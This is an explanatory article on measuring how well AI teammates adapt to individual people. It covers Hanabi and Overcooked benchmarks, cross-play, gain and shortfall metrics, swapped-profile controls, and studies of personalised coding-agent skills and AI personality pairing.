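# Measuring how well AI teammates adapt to individual people

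## Human-AI teams and the tasks used to study them

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and at least one AI system working on a shared task. The term covers a person and a program playing a card game as partners, a reconnaissance crew with an automated navigator, and an office team with an AI agent in its group chat. Researchers have mostly studied how well such teams perform. A narrower question is whether the AI works in a way that suits its particular human partner. People differ in skill, pace and taste, so an agent that does well with the average person may do badly with some individuals. This adaptation is hard to measure because a good result can come from the agent's ability, the person's ability, or the fit between the two. Much of the evidence comes from a few small tasks that researchers can repeat many times.

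### Teammate or tool

Most researchers use the term "AI teammate" for a system that takes its own actions, pursues a goal it shares with a person, and does work that depends on the person's work and vice versa. In *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, Berretta and colleagues (2023) place teaming at the most interdependent end of a scale of contact between people and machines. They also require social bonding for teaming.

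Few of the systems that researchers have called teammates meet this standard. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experiments by how the team members relied on one another. In the most common arrangement, used in 18 experiments, a program makes a recommendation, such as the breed of a dog in a photograph, and a person then decides. The person could have done the whole job alone, and Hughes and Habli find it hard to say what makes such a program more than a tool. Requiring a teammate to be more than a tool and to contribute abilities the person lacks would exclude 25 of the 54 experiments. The second requirement seems less justified, because it would exclude a person and an AI passing a ball back and forth in a football video game, who would ordinarily count as a team.

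Others draw the line between tool and teammate elsewhere or reject it. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) base the distinction on perception, saying that people can feel part of a team only if the AI seems to them to pursue goals and make decisions. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers to treat AI as a powerful tool, a role that *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) presents alongside that of teammate. For military systems, *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes the relation between a dog and its handler as a model, with the human giving the orders and bearing the responsibility. According to RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?*, ten researchers at a conference in November 2026 argued that what a system does, how people experience it and what responsibilities it should have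 are separate questions, which can have different answers for the same system.

Evidence from one workplace supports keeping these questions apart. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed users of an agent that a large technology company had placed in more than 20 of its teams. The agent could schedule a meeting or file a bug report without being asked, which is more initiative than most laboratory "teammates" have. Even so, its users had no settled idea of what it was. The dispute matters less for measurement than it might seem, because a program that only gives advice can still advise two people differently, although it gives researchers less behaviour to observe than a partner who acts all the time.

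### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI because good play requires reasoning about what a partner knows and intends. The players try to build one stack in each of five colours, from 1 up to 5. The deck has 50 cards, with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in each colour. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards.

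On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared information tokens, and each discard restores one. A played card succeeds if it comes next on its stack. Otherwise the card is lost and the team loses one of its three lives. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, from 0 to 25. Under the published rules a team that loses all its lives scores zero, but many researchers count the cards already on the stacks, so average scores from two papers may not be comparable.

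Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need, so players have to act on incomplete information. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) work through a typical case in *The Convention Gap*. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. From her hints, a player knows that one of her cards is red or blue and is not a 1. Given the cards she can see, it could be any of eight cards, and only three of these (one red 2 and two blue 4s) are playable. If she relies only on what the hints literally say, playing the card has a 5/8 chance of failing, and she should probably wait. But she may ask why her partner used a scarce hint token on this card, conclude that it must be playable, and play it. Experienced pairs rely heavily on such reasoning. In games from a website whose players publish a system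 of conventions, plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than the literal count predicts.

### Overcooked

In the video game Overcooked, players can see everything that is happening, and the difficulty lies in timing and dividing the work. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks move around a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points. At each time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

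The five standard kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks keep getting in each other's way. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter works better than carrying them around it, but this plan is not obvious.

Suppose one soup is ready and another pot needs one more onion. Given the kitchen's layout, the best plan is for the person to fetch the onion and the AI to serve the soup. But the person is standing near the dishes and goes for a dish instead. If the AI assumes that its partner will follow the best plan, it also goes for a dish. Both are then trying to serve the same soup, and the other pot still needs an onion.

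Some disagreements are about taste. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with orders for both onion soup and tomato soup, where using tomatoes takes many extra moves. An agent trained only to score points learned to make onion soup, the higher-scoring plan, so it gives little help to a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes.

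### Multi-turn work with a language model

A third kind of task is a conversation in which a person and a language model produce something together over several turns (a turn is one message from either side). Attig and colleagues contrast two ways of using a chatbot to write an email to a doctor. One person types a short request and sends the draft unchanged. The other reads the draft, refines the request and repeats this until the email meets their requirements. Only the second exchange is much of a partnership, because each side's next contribution depends on the other's last one.

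This task has no built-in score, so researchers have no ready measure of how well a model adapts to a person. An email is good if it does what its writer wanted, and two people can make the same first request and rightly want different emails, which leaves the model plenty of room to adapt. The working relationship can also last much longer than a game. Attig and colleagues describe a user who returns for emails one day and meeting agendas the next, and who gradually learns what the model can and cannot do.

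### Policies, self-play and cross-play

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, write it as π(a | o), the probability of taking action a after observation o. For example, an Overcooked policy might give a high probability to "interact" when the cook is holding an onion and facing a pot that needs one.

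Game-playing agents usually learn their policies by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and a training algorithm makes those that lead to more reward more likely. In self-play training, the same program controls every player, so the agent only works with itself. An agent's self-play score is its average score with a copy of itself, and its cross-play score is its average with other AI agents. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of cross-play, one with partners from separate runs of the same training method and one with partners built by unrelated methods. One Hanabi agent in the study averaged about 24 points with a copy of itself and nearly as many with partners from its own method, but only about 13.5 with partners built by unrelated methods.

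Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner one has never met. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. Nine of the levers give 1 point if both players pull the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest expected reward. Nine pairs tie at 1 point, and each training run settles on one of them arbitrarily, so two agents from separate runs will usually pull different levers and get nothing. Strangers who pick at random among the nine match one time in nine, for an expected 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one with a different reward, so two players who both use that difference to coordinate will pull it and get 0.9 points.

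Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, a training method that builds in this reasoning. It maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game essentially unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. A policy that depends on an arbitrary choice among those levers scores poorly on this average, so the best policy is to choose the 0.9-point lever.

An agent that has learned this pulls the 0.9 lever whoever its partner is. It coordinates with strangers without adapting to any of them, so success at zero-shot coordination is not in itself evidence that an agent adapts to a person. Hu and colleagues distinguish zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent learns about its teammates while working with them.

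### Why training with copies fails with people

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) uses "convention" to mean a regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. Driving on the left is a simple example. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes hypothetical robots that learn in self-play to swerve out of each other's way. Each training run settles on left or right at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

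Hanabi agents settle on stranger conventions. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. This works very well between copies of the same agent, but a person who is told "red" looks at their red cards and has no reason to play the newest one, so the turn is wasted. The agent is just as bad at interpreting the person's conventions.

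Planning for a perfect opponent rarely hurts an agent in competitive games, because the agent gains when the opponent blunders. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players. Carroll and colleagues give a small example in which an agent counts on its partner to secure 8 points and ends up with 1, the worst possible outcome.

Besides having conventions that clash with a new partner's, an agent that has only trained with itself has seen a narrow range of situations and may not respond usefully outside it. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) report in *OvercookedV2* that when a person leaves plates on several counters, such agents can end up standing in a corner or picking up and putting down the same onion. They then trained new agents, still only in self-play, from a wider range of starting situations. In Counter Circuit, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores fell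 from 104 points to 44. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a drop in score alone whether an agent and its new partner had incompatible conventions or one of them was in a situation it had not learned to handle.

### Measures and study designs

An objective measure is a quantity that researchers compute from results or recorded actions, such as the score, the number of errors or the time taken. A subjective measure is a person's own report or judgement of the partner, usually given on a 7-point agreement scale. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, participants rated statements such as "I understand the bot's intentions" from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They also compared two partners on a 7-point scale from "definitely the first bot" to "definitely the second bot".

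Researchers must also decide how many agents each person meets. In a within-subjects design, every participant works with every agent. McDonald and Gonzalez had 59 people play short rounds of Overcooked with two AI partners in each of the five kitchens and say after each pair of rounds which partner they preferred. *CooT* (2025) had participants play seven games with seven agents in every kitchen and then rank the agents, which they knew only by hat colour. This design compares each person with themselves, so an agent cannot look better just because stronger players were assigned to it. But people improve with practice and grow tired, so researchers randomise the order of the agents to keep these effects from always favouring the same one.

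In a between-subjects design, each participant meets a single agent. Experience with an earlier agent can't affect the results, but the researcher needs more participants and can't ask them which agent they prefer. In many studies, each participant meets more than one agent but not all of them. Siu and colleagues tested eight agents on 241 people. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and the researchers excluded the first game with each agent from the analysis.

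Who contributes the data can matter as much as the study's design. Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed an older collection of Hanabi games between people and three AI agents. The software picked an agent at random for each game, and people played as often as they liked. Of the 228 participants, 122 played with only one of the agents and 48 played with all three. Two people made 53% of all the human plays. An average over plays therefore mostly describes those two people, so Fukushima and colleagues also report averages that weight every participant equally.

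## What it means to adapt to one person

An AI cook adapts to a person only if it follows a different policy with her than it would with someone else, because of something about her, and the difference suits her. A cook that steps aside in the same way for anyone who walks towards it does not meet this definition, though someone watching one game might call it adaptive. Its behaviour depends on the person's, but it is a fixed agent because it has one policy for all partners, which includes a rule for people who come close. A cook that manages passably with everyone, quick or slow, by sticking to jobs that help whatever the other player does is useful, but it also treats everyone the same.

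Reacting and adapting are hard to separate in practice, because an agent often has only its partner's moves from which to learn who the partner is. They differ in how the agent uses earlier moves. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, let their agent choose its actions from the whole history of play, reasoning that it needs the history to tell types of teammate apart. Suppose two people have just made the same move in the same kitchen, one after five minutes of slow chopping and the other after five minutes of fast chopping. An agent that uses only the present state of the kitchen has to treat them alike, while an agent with a memory can leave the chopping to the fast one. A single long rule from histories to actions could describe everything the agent with a memory does, but the agent is still adaptive because what it has observed of this person changes how it plays from then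 on.

Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *The Role of Adaptation in Collective Human–AI Teaming*, define adaptation to a human partner as a robot changing its behaviour because of something it has learned about the person during the interaction. Requiring the learning to happen during the interaction seems too strict. An AI cook that starts work with a note that its partner hates chopping, and takes over the chopping, is adapting to that person even though it learned nothing on the job. Some of the examples in the paper are also close to mere reaction. One robot measures a person's muscle activity and takes over the physical effort once fatigue passes a preset threshold. If the threshold is the same for everyone, the robot is responding to fatigue more than to the person.

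### Ad hoc teamwork

The idea that an agent should work out whom it is playing with comes from research on ad hoc teamwork. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which tests how language models work with unfamiliar partners, traces this research back to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues gave the usual statement of the problem, which is to build an agent that can work well with teammates it has never met, on tasks they can all contribute to.

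In their opening example, a cyclist falls in a park in a foreign country, and several strangers who share no language run to help. Someone has to call an ambulance, someone has to check the cyclist's breathing, and someone should look for a doctor. Someone trained in first aid may be the best person to examine the cyclist, unless another stranger is a doctor. Similarly, in pick-up football, a good player will probably take the centre of the field among weaker players and a supporting role among stronger ones.

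Stone and colleagues compare the agent they want to a toolbox in which each tool suits one class of teammates. The agent also needs a way to identify which class it has met. Many later systems follow this plan. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes the dominant version. The agent starts with a list of possible teammate types, each with its own policy, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each type as it observes more moves. The survey also counts zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork, although Hu and colleagues distinguish the two.

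The test that Stone and colleagues proposed is less demanding than the toolbox. An experimenter draws a competent team from a pool and replaces a random member with the agent under test. The experimenter repeats this many times with each of two agents, and the one with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate. The experimenter doesn't check whether an agent treated two teams differently. Stone and colleagues expected a good player's best actions to vary a lot with its teammates, and if they do, a fixed agent should lose to a good adaptive one. But if the teammates in the pool are rather similar, a fixed agent with a sound all-round style could win.

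### Conformant and adaptive policies

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, call an all-round policy conformant if it performs reasonably across partners without any reasoning about which type of partner it has. The term comes from automated planning, where a conformant plan reaches its goal from every possible starting point without checking which is the real one. A traveller who always leaves two hours early is following a conformant plan, while an adaptive traveller checks the traffic before deciding when to leave.

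Training an agent with varied partners is a common way to prepare it for strangers, but it may produce either kind of policy. The training rewards a high average score, so if a conformant policy is easier to find and scores nearly as well, the agent may well learn it.

A team may score well even when the agent ignores its partner. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who is Helping Whom?* that in many Overcooked kitchens one player can do the whole job while the other stands idle. A person may also keep the team's score high by working around an agent that doesn't adapt, or by doing more of the work.

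### The gain from adaptation and the shortfall

Let V(p, h) be the team's average result when policy p works with person h. Two quantities then describe how well an agent a adapts to a group of people:

gain(a) = average over h of V(a, h) − the highest average that any fixed agent reaches

shortfall(a) = average over h of V(BR(h), h) − average over h of V(a, h)

BR(h), the best response to person h, is the policy that performs best with that person. The gain compares the agent's performance with that of the best single policy for everyone, and the shortfall compares it with that of an ideal partner for each person.

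An agent works in a kitchen with one of two human partners, who are equally common. Person L chops fast and person M delivers fast. An agent that concentrates on delivering is ideal for L and bad for M, and the reverse is true of an agent that concentrates on chopping. A balanced agent does some of each. A learning agent works out which person it is with and adjusts.

| Agent | With L | With M | Average | Gain | Shortfall |
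|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering | 10 | 4 | 7 | −1 | 3 |
| Chopping | 4 | 10 | 7 | −1 | 3 |
| Balanced | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Learning | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The balanced agent has the highest average of the fixed agents, 8, so the learning agent's gain is 9 − 8 = 1. The best responses score 10 with each person, so the learning agent's shortfall is 10 − 9 = 1.

The learning agent may fall one point short only because it needs time to identify its partner. If it plays the balanced policy for the first half of the game, scoring at a rate of 8, and the right specialised policy for the second half, scoring at a rate of 10, it averages 9. Identifying the person sooner would bring it closer to 10. If L chops an onion quickly 80% of the time and M does so 20% of the time, one quick chop raises the probability that the partner is L from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%.

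Gain and shortfall add up to 2 for every agent in the table because their sum is the difference between the average best-response score and the best fixed agent's score, which doesn't depend on the agent under test. This difference measures the value of knowing from the start who the partner is. If it is zero, even a perfect adapter can't beat the best fixed agent.

The balanced agent has the same success rate with every partner but adapts to none of them. An even record like this is easy to mistake for adaptation. In *NestRL*, Biswas and colleagues measure evenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of an agent's success rates across partners divided by their mean. They interpret their agent's high average success and low coefficient (0.03) as a sign that it adapts. In the kitchen example above, the coefficient is 0 for both the learning agent and the balanced one.

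Their own results give a reason for caution. The 0.03 comes from a version of the game in which every simulated partner could make every recipe, and there the agent usually committed to a recipe first and its partner followed. In another version, partners differed in which recipes they could make. The agent picked up an ingredient, waited for the partner's reaction, and often switched if the partner couldn't use it. This looks much more like adapting to a partner, yet the coefficient was higher, at 0.12. (The version with unequal partners also had more recipes, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

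The gain also depends on how common each kind of person is. If nine people in ten are like L, the delivering agent averages 9.4 and becomes the best fixed agent. The learning agent still averages 9, so its gain is −0.4. It adapts as before, and anyone like M would much rather work with it, but on average it now loses more from the time spent finding out what kind of partner it has than it gains from adapting. A researcher who looks only at the average would conclude that adaptation is a bad idea.

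### Measuring against the best response

Researchers already use versions of the shortfall. In *ROTATE*, Wang and colleagues define an agent's "cooperative regret" with a given teammate as the best response's result minus the agent's result. The shortfall is the average of this regret over partners. Since the best response's result doesn't depend on the agent under test, ranking agents by average shortfall gives the same order as ranking them by average score. Unlike the score alone, the shortfall also gives a sense of how much an agent could still improve, and with which partners.

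Some of that room for improvement may be unattainable. Wang and colleagues describe a one-step task in which two players each fetch one of two objects and succeed only if they fetch different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second. No single policy can match the best response to both teammates, because the agent has to choose before it has observed anything. If the game lasted a hundred rounds, the agent would have to guess only in the first. A researcher can therefore learn little about an agent's ability to adapt from a shortfall in a short game.

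*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides the agent's result by the best response's result instead of taking the difference, so the learning agent in the example would get 0.9 and the balanced agent 0.8. The ratio makes weak and strong partners easier to compare, because a shortfall of 1 point matters much more with a beginner whose team could have scored at most 4 than with an expert whose team could have scored 40. By this measure, the agents tested did worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. To combine results across partners, however, *ZSC-Eval* averages only the middle half of the ratios. This makes the average statistically steadier, but an agent could fail completely with one partner in five without lowering its score. That is a drawback in a measure of adaptation to individuals, since people with unusual needs may be the ones who most need an agent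 to adapt.

They also found that partners who behave differently may have much the same best response. For example, two people may take different routes round a kitchen and still both need someone to keep the pots full. For this reason, they choose test partners whose best responses differ. This is sensible because if one policy is the best response to everyone, no agent can show any gain from adapting.

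Both quantities are hard to compute for real people. Finding the best response to a person would require trying many policies with that person, so researchers usually train an approximate best response to a simulated partner. Measuring the gain requires the best fixed agent, because comparing an adaptive agent with a mediocre fixed one overstates the gain. A positive gain also does not prove that the agent's changes suited the particular people it met. Researchers can check this more directly by swapping agents between people.

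### How much there is to gain

Scores from a spaceship game called Team Space Fortress give some idea of the size of these numbers. One player, the bait, draws the fire of a rotating fortress, which opens its shield when it shoots. The other player, the shooter, then tries to hit the fortress through the gap. The team's score is how many times it destroys the fortress in a minute. Li, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, built a library of bait and shooter agents and published the scores of seven baits paired with seven shooters.

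If the seven shooters are equally likely partners, the best fixed bait averages 5.86 points, and choosing the best bait for each shooter raises the average to 6.04. Perfect knowledge of the partner therefore adds less than 0.2 points, or about 3%. The best fixed shooter averages 6.14 with the seven baits, and choosing the best shooter for each bait raises the average to 6.73, a gain about three times as large.

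The result was the opposite with human partners. Li and colleagues built an adaptive agent that compared a person's recent moves with each policy in the library, found the most similar one and switched to the policy that had scored best with it. They tested it over 15 one-minute games per person and counted only the last ten. The adaptive shooter did no better than either of two control agents. The adaptive bait scored 42% more than a bait that changed its policy at random before each game. Over the ten games, it was not significantly better than a bait that kept one randomly chosen policy throughout, although it was ahead in the first few, before people got used to the fixed bait.

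Li and colleagues' software classified most of the human baits as the same type, so the adaptive shooter chose the same policy 90% of the time, which they suggest explains its failure. Either the people were alike, in which case there was almost nothing to gain from adapting, or the library contained too few human-like baits to tell them apart. It's impossible to tell which from the scores. The experiment also doesn't measure the gain as defined above, because the fixed control agents used a randomly picked policy instead of the best one available.

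### Abilities, preferences and whose valuation counts

So far h has stood for what a person is good at. But people also differ in what they want, and Zhao and colleagues list preferences alongside capabilities, knowledge, intentions and favourite strategies. They allow several measures of whether adaptation has helped, including task performance, trust and engagement, which can give different results.

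Suppose that person L, who chops fast, is tired of chopping and would like to deliver for once. After working with each of the three fixed agents, L rates them out of 10:

| Agent | Team score with L | L's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering | 10 | 3 |
| Balanced | 8 | 6 |
| Chopping | 4 | 9 |

The delivering agent makes the most of L's ability but leaves L with the job L dislikes, while the chopping agent gives L the job L wants but lowers the team's score by 6 points. Which agent is the best response to L depends on what V measures. The restaurant's owner would presumably choose the score. L might choose the rating, or might care about the score as well.

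One way to combine the score and the rating is V = (1 − w) × score + w × rating, where w is the weight on L's wishes. The delivering agent is best if w is below 0.4, the balanced agent if w is between 0.4 and about 0.57, and the chopping agent if w is higher. So the balanced agent, which adapts to nobody, can be the best partner for L. But we can't find the right value of w by experiment, because choosing it means judging how much L's wishes should count against the team's result.

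Much of the technical work makes assumptions that avoid the problem. Mirsky and colleagues allow teammates to have their own goals, such as a footballer paid a bonus for each goal scored, but assume that these don't conflict with the common task. In *ZSC-Eval*, a simulated partner earns extra reward for the behaviours it prefers, while the other player trains on the team's score alone. The "best response" is the policy that earns the highest team score given the partner's preferences, and an agent could match it perfectly without ever satisfying those preferences.

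## Testing whether the benefit comes from fitting this person

An agent often does better with notes about its partner than without them, but this alone is weak evidence that it has adapted to that person. Notes about one programmer might include an instruction to run the tests before finishing, which is good advice for working with any programmer. A researcher therefore also needs to test the agent with notes about somebody else and with notes meant for everyone.

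### The four arms

A study can separate these possibilities with four arms, or sets of trials, that differ only in the profile the agent receives: none, the person's own, another person's, or a generic one drawn from many people. A profile can be a page of instructions, a record of past behaviour, or whatever an agent has learned by training with someone.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
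|---|---|
| Own profile and no profile | The whole effect of adding the profile, personal or not |
| Another person's profile and no profile | The effect of a profile made for someone else |
| Own profile and another person's | How much it matters whose profile the agent has |
| Own profile and generic profile | What personalising adds to good general advice |

Comparing a person's own profile with another person's means comparing matched and swapped pairings. In the kitchen example, the matched pairings (L with the delivering agent and M with the chopping agent) average 10 points, the swapped pairings average 4, and the generic, balanced agent averages 8. The matched pairings therefore score 6 points more than the swapped ones, but only 2 more than the balanced agent. The other 4 points are the harm done by the wrong specialist, which nobody would suffer if everyone had the balanced agent.

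The swap is still useful because it cancels out differences in general quality. If an engineer made the delivering agent faster, so that it scored 3 points more with everyone, the matched average would rise to 11.5 and the swapped average to 5.5, so the difference would still be 6.

Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, found much the same pattern in real data. They trained a language model with added components to sort news articles into 15 categories, using six articles from the user's history. The model was right 79.4% of the time with the user's own history and 69.2% of the time with a random other user's, a swap difference of about 10 points. But a version trained to work without history was right 77.1% of the time, so the gain from the user's own history was only 2.3 points.

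The no-profile arm can also be misleading. When Romanova and colleagues blanked out the histories for a model trained with them, its accuracy fell to 74.5%, which would have made the gain look twice as large. The model had learned to rely on histories, so a fair no-profile arm needs an agent built to work without them.

Another person's history also tends to be about other subjects, so a random swap changes the topic along with the person. Romanova and colleagues tried replacements that resembled the original more closely. The swap difference shrank from 10 points to 3.6 with a similar user's history, and to 0.9 with an artificial history assembled from other people's articles to match the original in category and wording. For users whose data was not used in training, the advantage of their own history over a similar user's was 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2, so there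 may have been no advantage. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a similar control, replacing a record in someone's profile with another user's record on similar content.

However, a closely matched swap can remove real adaptation from the measurement. If someone always writes about football, an agent that uses this fact is adapting to them in a modest way, and the swap won't count it. Close matching is the right control for a claim that the agent has learned something about a person beyond their usual subjects.

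The people or programs judging an agent's work can also respond to the wrong profile. *UXBench Pro* (2026) had evaluators compare chatbot replies written with and without a user's profile. Evaluators who couldn't see the profile preferred the reply written without it in 62.5% of comparisons, compared with 54.8% for those who could see it. Showing evaluators a scrambled profile instead removed 57% of this drop, so the other 43% did not depend on having the true profile.

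### Personalised instructions for coding agents

Huang, Du and Lan (2026) used all four arms in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* A coding agent is a language model that edits and runs software for a developer. The researchers gave the agent a "skill", a text file describing how a particular developer likes to work, which the agent reads before it starts. For example, a skill might record that the developer prefers small local changes to broad rewrites.

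They began with 8,866 recorded sessions from public software projects but could rerun only 206, from 13 developers. They randomly chose about 80% of each developer's sessions for writing the skill and kept the rest for testing. They repeated this split five times, which gave 210 test runs in each arm. A simple program drafted each skill, and a language model then revised it, with instructions to drop any rule not supported by at least two of the developer's messages in different sessions. In the tests, one language model played the developer and another graded the agent's work out of 100.

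| Skill given to the agent | Score | Runs with a follow-up request | Tokens per run | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.27 | 24.8% | 442,000 | 92 |
| The developer's own | 67.64 | 31.0% | 597,000 | 106 |
| Another developer's | 67.75 | 27.6% | 521,000 | 100 |
| Generic | 68.38 | 30.0% | 644,000 | 105 |

Another developer's skill, picked at random, raised the score by 2.5 points, about as much as the developer's own skill, which raised it by 2.4. A study with only the first two arms might have credited that 2.4-point rise to personalisation. The generic skill scored highest and was the only one to beat no skill by a statistically significant margin, but its lead over the personal skills was not significant. Leaving the developer's own sessions out of the generic skill lowered its score by just 0.01, so its benefit did not come from including that developer's information.

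All the skills seem to have helped by making the agent more thorough. The agent reported a successful check of its work in 43% of runs with no skill, and in 54% to 59% of runs with each of the three skills. It also used 35% more tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) with a personal skill than with no skill, and 46% more with the generic one. Personal skills didn't save the simulated developer any effort, since follow-up requests became more common.

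Inaccuracy does not explain why the personal skills failed. Two computer science students checked 91 statements from a sample of the skills against the developers' sessions, and each found at least weak support for about 87% of them. An agent can have a fairly accurate description of its partner and still benefit no more than it would from a description of someone else.

These results can't rule out a small benefit from fitting the skill to the person. The study had only 13 developers, and its significance tests treat the five splits as independent although they draw on the same sessions. The generic skill also had 25 rules, against an average of 14 in the personal ones, so its slight lead may come from covering more situations.

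One result did favour personalisation. On the 12 test tasks where the developer had at least six earlier sessions on related work, the personal skill beat another developer's by 8.9 points and the generic one by 5.7. Huang and colleagues conclude that personalisation needs a rich history. That is plausible, but 12 tasks from one split are very few. Topic is again a problem too, because a skill written from sessions on similar work may suit the work more than the developer. A skill from another developer who does the same kind of work would be a better control than one from a developer picked at random.

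### Pairing people with AI personalities

Researchers can also test for fit without writing a profile of each person, by building agents with different personalities, pairing them with people at random and seeing which combinations do well. Fit then appears as a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of changing the agent depends on the person. In the kitchen, replacing the chopping agent with the delivering agent raises the score by 6 points with L and lowers it by 6 with M. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 12 points. It would be zero if the delivering agent were simply better and helped L and M equally, or if M were simply a weaker player who scored below L by the same amount with either agent.

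*Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2026) looked for such interactions among 1,258 people in the United States. Each person worked with an agent based on GPT-4o for 40 minutes, making online advertisements for a think tank's report. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an advertisement.

Ju and Aral prompted each agent to be high or low on each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), randomising each trait separately. They used a ten-question survey to measure the same traits in the people. The pairs produced 7,266 advertisements, and outside raters scored the text, the image and how likely they were to click.

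Some traits mattered whoever the partner was. On average, extraverted agents led to better text and conscientious agents led to worse text. More open people produced better text, and more extraverted people produced worse text. Conscientious and agreeable people reported better teamwork. Only the effects of the agents' traits are clearly causal, because Ju and Aral could not randomise people's traits. A company that knew only these averages would have no reason to personalise, and might give everyone an extraverted agent with low conscientiousness.

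Their model of the pairings can be written, for one human trait H and one agent trait A, as

quality = a·H + b·A + c·(H × A)

where H runs from 0 to 1 and A is 0 for a low-trait agent or 1 for a high-trait one. (The full model has all five traits on each side.) Switching to a high-trait agent changes quality by b + c·H, so c shows how much the effect of the switch depends on the person.

The three strongest pairing effects on overall quality were all negative: extraverted people with conscientious agents, conscientious people with agreeable agents, and neurotic people with conscientious agents. Some pairings had positive effects on text quality, including extraverted people with extraverted agents and conscientious people with conscientious agents. Ju and Aral conclude that partners with different traits do better than partners who share a trait. It's hard to see how this follows, since all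 three harmful pairings combine different traits and the partners in both of these favourable pairings share a trait.

Ju and Aral also suggest that the harmful pairings put determined or volatile people with agents that don't challenge them. Their evidence for this is slight. Agents pushed back in fewer than 1% of messages, and the pushback rates they compared between pairings differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The personality prompts also had only small effects on how the agents wrote, between 0.12 and 0.17 standard deviations on the combined measures.

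Participants also answered a 35-item questionnaire about teamwork. Together, the pairings had a detectable effect on answers about the social side of teamwork (support, effort and cohesion), but no single pairing had one on its own after correction for the number of tests.

In a field test, Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where the ads received nearly five million impressions. Advertisements with better images got more clicks, and those with better text cost less per click. This is good evidence that the raters were measuring something of practical value, but weaker evidence for any particular pairing. After allowing for quality, only one pairing, neurotic people with neurotic agents, had a significantly higher click rate, and it was not among the three strongest pairings for overall quality. MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI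 collaboration?* (2026) notes that Ju and Aral co-founded a company developing AI personalisation technology.

### From an interaction to a demonstrated gain

Five human traits and five agent traits make 25 pairings to test. If no pairing had any effect, a researcher who accepted every result with a p-value below 0.05 would expect 1.25 false positives. The chance of at least one would be about 72% if the tests were independent.

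Ju and Aral reduced this risk with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/25, or 0.002, the next with 0.004, and so on. The researcher accepts every result up to the last one that passes, which limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results to 5%. The pairing of extraverted people with conscientious agents passed easily, but the pairing of neurotic people with conscientious agents barely passed, with a corrected p-value of 0.049. The correction works within one group of tests at a time, and the experiment had several groups, so there were more than 25 chances to find a significant result.

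Effects that pass such a filter tend to look larger than they are, because effects overestimated by chance are more likely to pass. The coefficients also compare people at opposite ends of a trait's scale. Most people are somewhere in between, so the differences an assignment rule could use would usually be smaller than the coefficients suggest.

Even a real interaction doesn't show that people should have different partners. Suppose agent A scores 10 with L and 6 with M, and agent B scores 7 with L and 5 with M. A leads by 3 points with L and 1 with M, an interaction of 2 points, but both people should work with A. Similarly, conscientious agents, which did worse on text on average, may be a bad choice for extraverts and a slightly less bad choice for most other people.

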